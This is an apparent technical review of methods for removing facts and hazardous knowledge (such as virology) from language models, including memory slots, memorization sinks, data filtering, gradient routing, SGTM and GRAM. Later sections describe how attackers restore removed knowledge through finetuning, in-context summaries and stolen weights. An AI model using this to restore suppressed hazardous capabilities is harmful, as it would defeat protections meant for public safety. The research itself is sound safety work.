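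One response is to delete the supporting facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that this makes forgetting much deeper while the model remains useful. However, the model also loses true statements that nobody asked to remove. For example, to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano, it would have to forget that the mountain has a crater or forget how craters form.

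If a model can still infer a deleted fact, the deletion has failed when the goal is to keep someone's medical condition private, but not when the goal is untraining. Even a model retrained without any sentence that calls Mount Fuji a volcano would still know about its crater and could infer that it is one.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have deleted pretrained facts from a learned-key memory layer and then tested whether they were gone. The closest is in *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (Shah et al., 2023), which made a classifier forget one of its classes. The classifier used a discrete key-value bottleneck, a design by Träuble and colleagues that resembles a memory layer. Each input selects a few entries from tables of paired keys and values, and only those values and a final decoder are trainable. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) notes that this worked without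 retraining.

A class is easier to delete than a fact because a full set of labeled examples makes its entries simple to find, and no other class implies it. The parts of the network before the bottleneck stay frozen, so they presumably distinguish the class as well as before, and a few labeled examples might be enough to teach it again.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) gives every training image its own entry in an external memory, and the model learns to predict the label from the image and its entry together. To unlearn an image, the developer deletes its entry. This works because the developer knows which entry belongs to which image. A learned-key layer chooses its slots by content and keeps no record of which slots belong to which training example.

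An experiment on a learned-key layer wouldn't take much compute, since Lin and colleagues' model has only 1.3 billion parameters. A researcher could pretrain one model on text containing a few hundred invented facts, some appearing once and others in a hundred different documents, and a second model on the same text without them. After clearing the slots that seem to hold a fact in the first model, the researcher could ask it reworded questions, probe its internal states, and retrain both models briefly to see whether the first learns the fact faster. Clearing an equal number of other slots that the model reads when answering the same questions would show how much of the effect is general damage. The researcher could also compare replacement values. Setting a slot to zero can do harm because the rest of the network was trained with a nonzero value there, and the average value of similar slots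 may do less harm.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

A developer can try to separate facts during pretraining if they are hard to separate afterward. Zhao and colleagues introduced *limited memory language models*, which are trained to look facts up in an external database rather than memorize them. The original version writes a text query and searches a table of subjects, relations and objects. Feldman and colleagues made the lookup more flexible in Co-LMLM.

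1. Before pretraining, a small program marks the spans of text that state facts, such as a date or the name of a spouse, and writes a question that each span answers.
2. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the ordinary text and a marker that announces a fact. The marked spans themselves don't count toward the loss, so training never rewards the model for memorizing them.
3. The same training makes the model's internal state at the marker similar to its internal state after the matching question.
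4. The finished model runs over the whole corpus once. Its state at each marker becomes a key in the store, and the text of the span becomes the value.
5. When the model later produces a marker, a search program finds the closest key and inserts its text, and the model continues from there.

The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. A developer can read any entry, trace it to its source document, and delete it.

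Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They added the authors' biographies to the store, finetuned a 360-million-parameter model on them, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. The benchmark compares the result with a model that never trained on those authors, and a p-value above 0.05 means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. Co-LMLM passed without getting worse at the other questions, whereas an ordinary model unlearned with NPO did get worse at them.

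The result shows that deletion from the store can match untraining, but the test was fairly easy. The model learned the biographies in ten rounds of finetuning after pretraining, and because they describe fictional authors, no other pages mention the same facts. The test could also have missed a real difference between deletion and untraining.

A better guide to pretrained facts is what the model can do with retrieval switched off. These are the scores of the 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, next to those of an ordinary model of the same size with the same training text:

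| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a factual sentence) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that the design moves factual knowledge from the weights to the store. The large drops between the last two columns show that the model relies on the store, but comparing it with the ordinary model is a fairer test of their conclusion. On T-REx, Co-LMLM without retrieval scores far below the ordinary model, which supports the conclusion. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it scores almost as well, so its weights may hold nearly as many of those facts. An ordinary model this small holds few of them, and some right answers are probably guesses.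 Co-LMLM was also never trained with the marker blocked, so its weights may hold more facts than these scores suggest.

Deleting an entry may not remove the fact, because the model falls back on ordinary prediction when no key is similar enough to the query. After a developer deletes the entry for Darrieux's mother tongue, the model answers from its weights and may still produce "French". The store also has a separate entry for every place in the corpus that states a fact, so the developer has to find all of them. Related entries, such as those for Mount Fuji's crater, remain, and the model may still infer the deleted fact from them. A readable store does make the fact's known copies much easier to find than they would be in a table of unlabeled numbers.

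### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues keep memorized material inside the network but decide in advance which neurons store it. They divide the neurons in each feed-forward block into a shared group, which is active for all text, and a pool of *memorization sinks*. Each training document has an identifier that determines which sinks are active for it, so the same sinks are active every time the document appears. Switching off the sinks after training should remove what the model memorized.

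The memorized text ends up in the sinks because of interference, although nothing forces it there. The shared neurons learn something about a document, and then thousands of updates for other documents partly overwrite it. The document's sinks are active for fewer other documents, so they keep what they learn. Once the sinks predict the document well, little error remains to push the shared neurons toward memorizing it, and what those neurons had memorized fades. Training constantly reinforces anything that many documents have in common, so it stays in the shared neurons.

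They also tried the more obvious approach of letting repeated documents update only the reserved neurons. The model learned less well, and removing the reserved neurons hurt it increasingly as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. So even if a model stores a fact in known neurons, it may depend on those neurons for other things.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the model's loss on memorized stories and its loss on new ones. A good deal of memorization remained in the shared neurons. The experiment also measured memory of exact wording rather than knowledge of facts.

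A year later, the same researchers turned to facts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each block has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determines which 100 sinks are active for it. To unlearn an article, the developer activates the sinks of the most similar other article instead.

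They measured knowledge of a fact by the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. They then sorted the facts in the removed articles by comparing them with a model trained without those articles:

- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and the retrained model doesn't know them. Switching to the other sinks removed most of this knowledge.
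- *Inferred facts* also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway. They survived.
- *Shared facts* appear in several articles, and they survived too.

This is very close to what untraining should do. By contrast, finetuning with NPO reduced knowledge of the shared facts about as fast as it reduced knowledge specific to the article.

The relearning test was also convincing. The researchers trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, switched off the books' sinks, and retrained it on part of the books. Its loss on the rest fell about as fast as that of a model that had never seen the books. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered within 10 steps.

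But the experiments only switch sinks off, and the weights still contain the article. Anyone who has the weights and can regenerate the list of sinks from the title can switch them on again, so for a published model this is closer to suppression than erasure. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could permanently set the article's sinks to zero, but this is impractical for more than a few articles. Any two articles share 1.25 sinks per block on average, so one deletion does little harm to the others, but 55 deletions would zero about half of the pool.

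The developer also has to decide before pretraining what counts as a source. If the sources are articles, the developer can make the model forget the article about Darrieux but not the single fact that she spoke French, because other articles mention it and the shared neurons have probably learned it. A request to delete one fact everywhere doesn't correspond to any set of sinks, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a source.

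## Removing hazardous knowledge by deciding where it is stored

Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is a single fact, but the knowledge that most worries AI developers is much broader. To help someone make a biological weapon, a model would need many facts and laboratory procedures, learned from thousands of documents. A developer couldn't find the slots for all of this knowledge by asking the model a few questions.

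Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Routing* that ordinary biology includes much of what a weapon maker needs to know. Removing only the text about weapons might leave a model able to work out the rest, while removing all of biology would make it useless to biologists.

Several methods decide before pretraining where the model will store knowledge of a subject, then delete that part of the network, so they don't have to search for the knowledge later. They resemble the memorization sinks of Ghosal and colleagues, but use a few large compartments for whole subjects.

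### Unlearning after training and filtering before it

Much of the research in this area uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. Experts wrote questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what someone would need to cause harm. The paper that introduced WMDP also introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which finetunes a trained model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal state.

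Later tests showed that methods of this kind mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to protect models against tampering and concluded that at most a few hundred steps of finetuning can undo them. They also tested circuit breaking, a newer method that works similarly to RMU. It quickly stopped working when they finetuned the model on general Wikipedia articles, so a user could remove the protection by accident.

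The alternative is *data filtering*, which removes hazardous documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of technical terms from WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining text. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents. Their weak filter used a trained classifier to put the harmless ones back during the last stage of training.

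The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when the prompt didn't list the answer choices. They also resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens from the biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood.

Researchers therefore judge other methods against filtering. Its main drawback is that it produces a single model with a fixed set of subjects, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but withhold it from everyone else has to train two models.

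### Gradient routing

*Gradient routing* means deciding during training which parameters each kind of data may change. Cloud and colleagues do this by replacing an activation a, the output of some part of the network, with

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·constant(a)

where "constant" again marks a quantity that carries no gradient. The value of a′ always equals a, so the model's predictions stay the same. But if m is 0, no gradient passes back through that activation to the parameters behind it. Lin and colleagues use nearly the same expression to freeze memory slots. Their mask depends on which slots the model reads, while in gradient routing it depends on a label attached to the text.

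The main test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total.

1. *Expand*: add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. *Route*: train on all the stories, but on selected words in the forest stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers.
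3. *Ablate*: delete the extra neurons, then finetune briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, after correcting for the general damage it caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, but the model also became worse at the other stories.

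Gradient routing can remove more than a filter when some forest stories are unlabeled, because a filter lets those stories through and the model learns from them as usual. Cloud and colleagues propose that gradient routing avoids this through *absorption*. The labeled stories teach the extra neurons about forests. These neurons then help predict the unlabeled forest stories, so less error remains to train the rest of the network. In a separate experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal state. That dimension also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed.

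They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two WMDP documents. The table shows the loss at each stage:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
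|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| The same papers, ignoring the 20 routed words | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion initially hurt performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, so it damaged the whole model. The repair brought performance on ordinary text almost back to normal, while the loss on the biology papers stayed 0.18 higher than before deletion. The effect also extended to words that had not been routed. However, the effect is small, and retraining on two documents is a weak test of relearning.

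### Selective GradienT Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the subject they want to remove. In their largest model, this came to one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per block, or about 4 million of 254 million parameters. The label on each text determines what happens during training:

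| Text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | Used and trained | Used but not trained |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Set to zero | Used and trained |
| Unlabeled | Used and trained | Used and trained |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model can work without them because of the training described in the second row. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then discards those for parameters that the text shouldn't update. This disturbs training less than blocking gradients at the activations, which also alters the gradients for earlier parts of the network.

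To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is about 0.7% of the Spanish an ordinary model would have trained on if a filter had missed the same unlabeled text. This percentage, called *leakage*, stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. It also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

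Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring how strongly unlabeled text would change each part of a trained model. Spanish text would mainly change the reserved parameters, as expected if absorption occurs. But it would change the other parameters almost as much as English text would, so the size of the changes can't fully explain the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

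The second experiment removed biology from the 254-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained natural errors. For comparison, one filter removed only articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The next table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high number means poor performance on that subject.

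| Subject | SGTM | Biology filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models trained on other articles in the time freed by filtering. SGTM removed the most biology. It lost less of the related science than the stricter filter did, but much more than the biology filter. Whether this is a good trade depends on how dangerous it would be to leave in the last few percent of biology.

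Relearning tests gave similar results for SGTM and filtering. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's loss, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. The strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, the other filtered model 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU only 13 million.

SGTM's slightly worse general performance might make it slower to learn any subject, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early to match that performance. SGTM still took about as long to learn biology as the model trained with the biology filter. However, SGTM's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

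These models were too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so all the results are about predicting text. SGTM in this form also doesn't give developers a good biology model for trusted users. Even with the reserved parameters left on, an ordinary model could match it on biology with 85% less training. A looser version lowered this figure to 30%. It also lowered the figure after deletion to 88%, which means it removed somewhat less biology knowledge.

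### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for offering different knowledge to different users. They work at AE Studio and Anthropic, among other places, and published the method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in July 2026. It adds several small networks, or modules, to the feed-forward block in every layer, one for each hazardous subject. The output of the enlarged block is

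h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary block, the other E_i are the modules, and each m_i is a switch set to 0 or 1. The ordinary block is always on. In a mixture-of-experts model, a trained router chooses the experts for each token. GRAM has no such router, because the label on the training text sets the switches during training and the developer sets them afterwards.

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and always learns, while the rest of the network learns from that text only with a certain probability. On general text, the modules are usually off, but the training program sometimes switches on a random one so that the model works well with or without a module on.

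The results use a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it had the same loss. A ratio of 0.7 means that the model predicts a text as well as the ordinary model did 70% of the way through training. In a small model of children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the rest of the network learned from the stories meant for the modules:

| Rest of the network learns from these stories | General stories | Topic with its module on | Topic with its module off | Module off, after finetuning on the topic |
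|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the rest of the network learn makes the model better at everything, including the topics meant to be removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as "temporarily frozen" when the model learns from hazardous text, but in the main experiment on real data, they were frozen for only about half of the hazardous batches.

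That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of general text. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each had about 40 million tokens of text and a module of 49 million parameters. The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so that differences in the results would reflect subject rather than layout.

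Switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on general text. The researchers then finetuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM again did about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt, a method that unlearns by training a finished model to make uncertain predictions, lost most of its effect. Filtering required five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM required one.

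Four modules that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues report results for the five with at most one module on and for the one with all four on. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, even though training never switched all four on together. This suggests that the other ten combinations would work too, but Roland and colleagues don't report results for them.

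They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared them with a filtered model that kept virology. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and removal improved with size when measured against an ordinary model of the same size. But larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects.

Resistance to finetuning also seemed to improve with model size, but the attack was smaller relative to the training text of larger models. It always used half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of each subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The evidence is also limited because there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and a change in the training procedure distorted GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters.

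A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train one filtered model and then add each hazardous subject through a separate LoRA. In the main experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM. The LoRAs interfered with each other when several were on, but a developer who has good labels and needs only one subject at a time may not need GRAM.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random. On unlabeled text, GRAM switched on every module and trained the whole network. In a model with 400 million parameters, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRAs. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The test only covered the model with all modules off, so it doesn't show how well the modules work when they are switched on for a trusted user.

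Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested the method on a model as large as the leading ones.

### How this differs from memory slots

Memory slots and GRAM's modules both store knowledge in parts of a network that a developer can remove, but they differ in three ways that affect removal.

| Method | How the developer knows the location | What the developer removes | Whether the backbone learns the material |
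|---|---|---|---|
| Memory slots, for knowledge from pretraining | Has to find it afterwards | Single slots of about a thousand numbers | Yes |
| Memory slots, for facts added later | Training determined it | A few slots | No, if it stays frozen |
| Memorization sinks | The source determines it | 100 neurons per block | Partly, though later training overwrites much of it |
| SGTM | The label determines it | About 4 million parameters | Not from labeled text |
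| GRAM | The label determines it | About 49 million parameters | From about half of the labeled text |

The most important difference between these methods is what the backbone learns. Training a memory layer in the usual way doesn't limit this, while SGTM keeps the backbone from learning from labeled text at all. GRAM only reduces how often the backbone learns from such text, but its results suggest that this can be enough to match filtering.

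A GRAM module is also much larger than a memory slot, with as many parameters as about 48,000 of the slots in Lin and colleagues' model. It is far too large for removing a single fact, such as Darrieux's mother tongue, but it has room for procedures as well as facts. The module also spans every layer, whereas Lin and colleagues' memory table feeds into only one. This difference may matter, because SGTM worked less well when Shilov and colleagues let the target text change the attention heads and some of the feed-forward weights.

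Smaller units can still be enough to remove a whole subject. Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as one source alongside 5,000 topic clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, even prompts optimized to extract text from the books worked no better than they did on a model never trained on them. Virology would be harder to remove because it shares much more with the rest of the training text than a series of novels does.

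A developer could try to combine the two ideas by reserving part of a memory table for hazardous subjects. Training on text labeled as virology would update only the reserved slots, and the model couldn't read those slots when processing general text. On unlabeled text, the model could read and update any slot, which absorption requires. After pretraining, the developer would clear the reserved slots. This proposal appears to be untested, and it could fail in at least two ways. The reserved slots might hold the facts of virology while the skill of using them developed elsewhere in the model, or the model might never learn virology well enough to be useful to trusted users.

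An n-gram table would be a worse place to isolate hazardous knowledge. It selects rows by wording, so the model would look up some of the same rows for a text about computer viruses as for one about influenza. Reserving those rows for hazardous text would make them unavailable for harmless text, and sharing them would mix hazardous knowledge with harmless knowledge.

### Missing and wrong labels

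All of these methods depend on someone labeling the hazardous text, and real labels are inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues can catch 98% of the relevant documents, but most of what it flags at that setting is harmless. Settings that flag less text would miss more of the relevant documents. Missed documents may also matter more for larger models, which can learn from fewer examples.

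Absorption is the best reply to this objection, and the Spanish and GRAM experiments support it. But in both, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labeled text still resembled the unlabeled text. A real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as informal discussions or papers with unusual vocabulary. The reserved parameters might then never learn the features they need to absorb such text. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

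The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because a working classifier labeled the articles. But the results are harder to interpret, since nobody knows which articles it mislabeled.

With either method, false alarms also remove harmless knowledge from the final model. If a classifier labels a harmless chemistry paper as hazardous, a filter discards it, while SGTM trains the reserved parameters on it and later deletes what they learned. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM did somewhat worse than filtering at almost every error rate on text whose knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

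### Working out what is missing

A model might infer the deleted knowledge from the science it keeps, as with Mount Fuji and its crater. Filtering has the same weakness, so a method that matches filtering has it too. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem, because some hazardous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

One reply is that a model can infer only some of the knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model can't easily deduce the result of a particular experiment from a textbook. They contrast scientific knowledge with toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge and which filtering prevents less reliably.

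This is a good reason to expect some protection, but the protection will probably weaken as models improve. The larger GRAM models were already better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, and a model that can do original research may be able to reconstruct a missing step. The experiments on gradient routing all measured loss, not whether a model could complete a hazardous task, and a model that predicts virology papers badly can still give useful help.

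### Retraining released weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can finetune it, so the developer has to delete the hazardous module before release and not just switch it off, as with memorization sinks. Even after deletion, an attacker can teach the model the subject again.

The experiments mostly show how much effort an attack takes. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack than theirs would partly succeed even against filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of finetuning isn't very much, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to obtain. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and these are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material.

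A company that keeps its weights private still has to store the hazardous modules on its servers to serve trusted users, so anyone who steals the complete model gets them too. With separately filtered models, the company could keep the hazardous version somewhere more secure.

### Models that keep learning

A model can also regain deleted knowledge from what it reads after deployment. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of WMDP's biology papers. Their filtered models answered these questions well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the developer had removed.

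Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever that text comes from. The combination was stronger than either method alone, but no model withstood an attack that used both finetuning and the summaries.

A commenter on Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post about GRAM argues that removal is still worthwhile because the developer of a private model can monitor users' prompts, and because an attacker who has to supply a whole subject in the prompt needs more computation than one whose model already contains it. Both points are reasonable, but monitoring doesn't help with published weights. It also relies on a classifier to recognize hazardous text, much like the one that labeled the training data.

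The problem is greater if the model stores what it reads in its parameters. A system that used sparse memory finetuning to learn from new documents every day could store virology knowledge in its memory slots long after the developer had deleted the virology module. Each document might add little, but the additions would persist and could become available to users who never supplied any hazardous text.

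Training on harmless text seems less of a threat. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't improve on WMDP's biology questions during 12,000 steps of finetuning on Wikipedia articles. But it isn't yet clear whether GRAM's separation would survive ordinary instruction tuning, which Roland and colleagues think could strengthen or weaken it.

Memory slots might make later learning easier to control. With a frozen backbone and a write log, a developer who discovers a hazardous document could undo the memory updates it caused. The developer could also check each document before the model learns from it. Neither safeguard would catch hazardous knowledge that the model pieced together from many individually harmless-looking documents.
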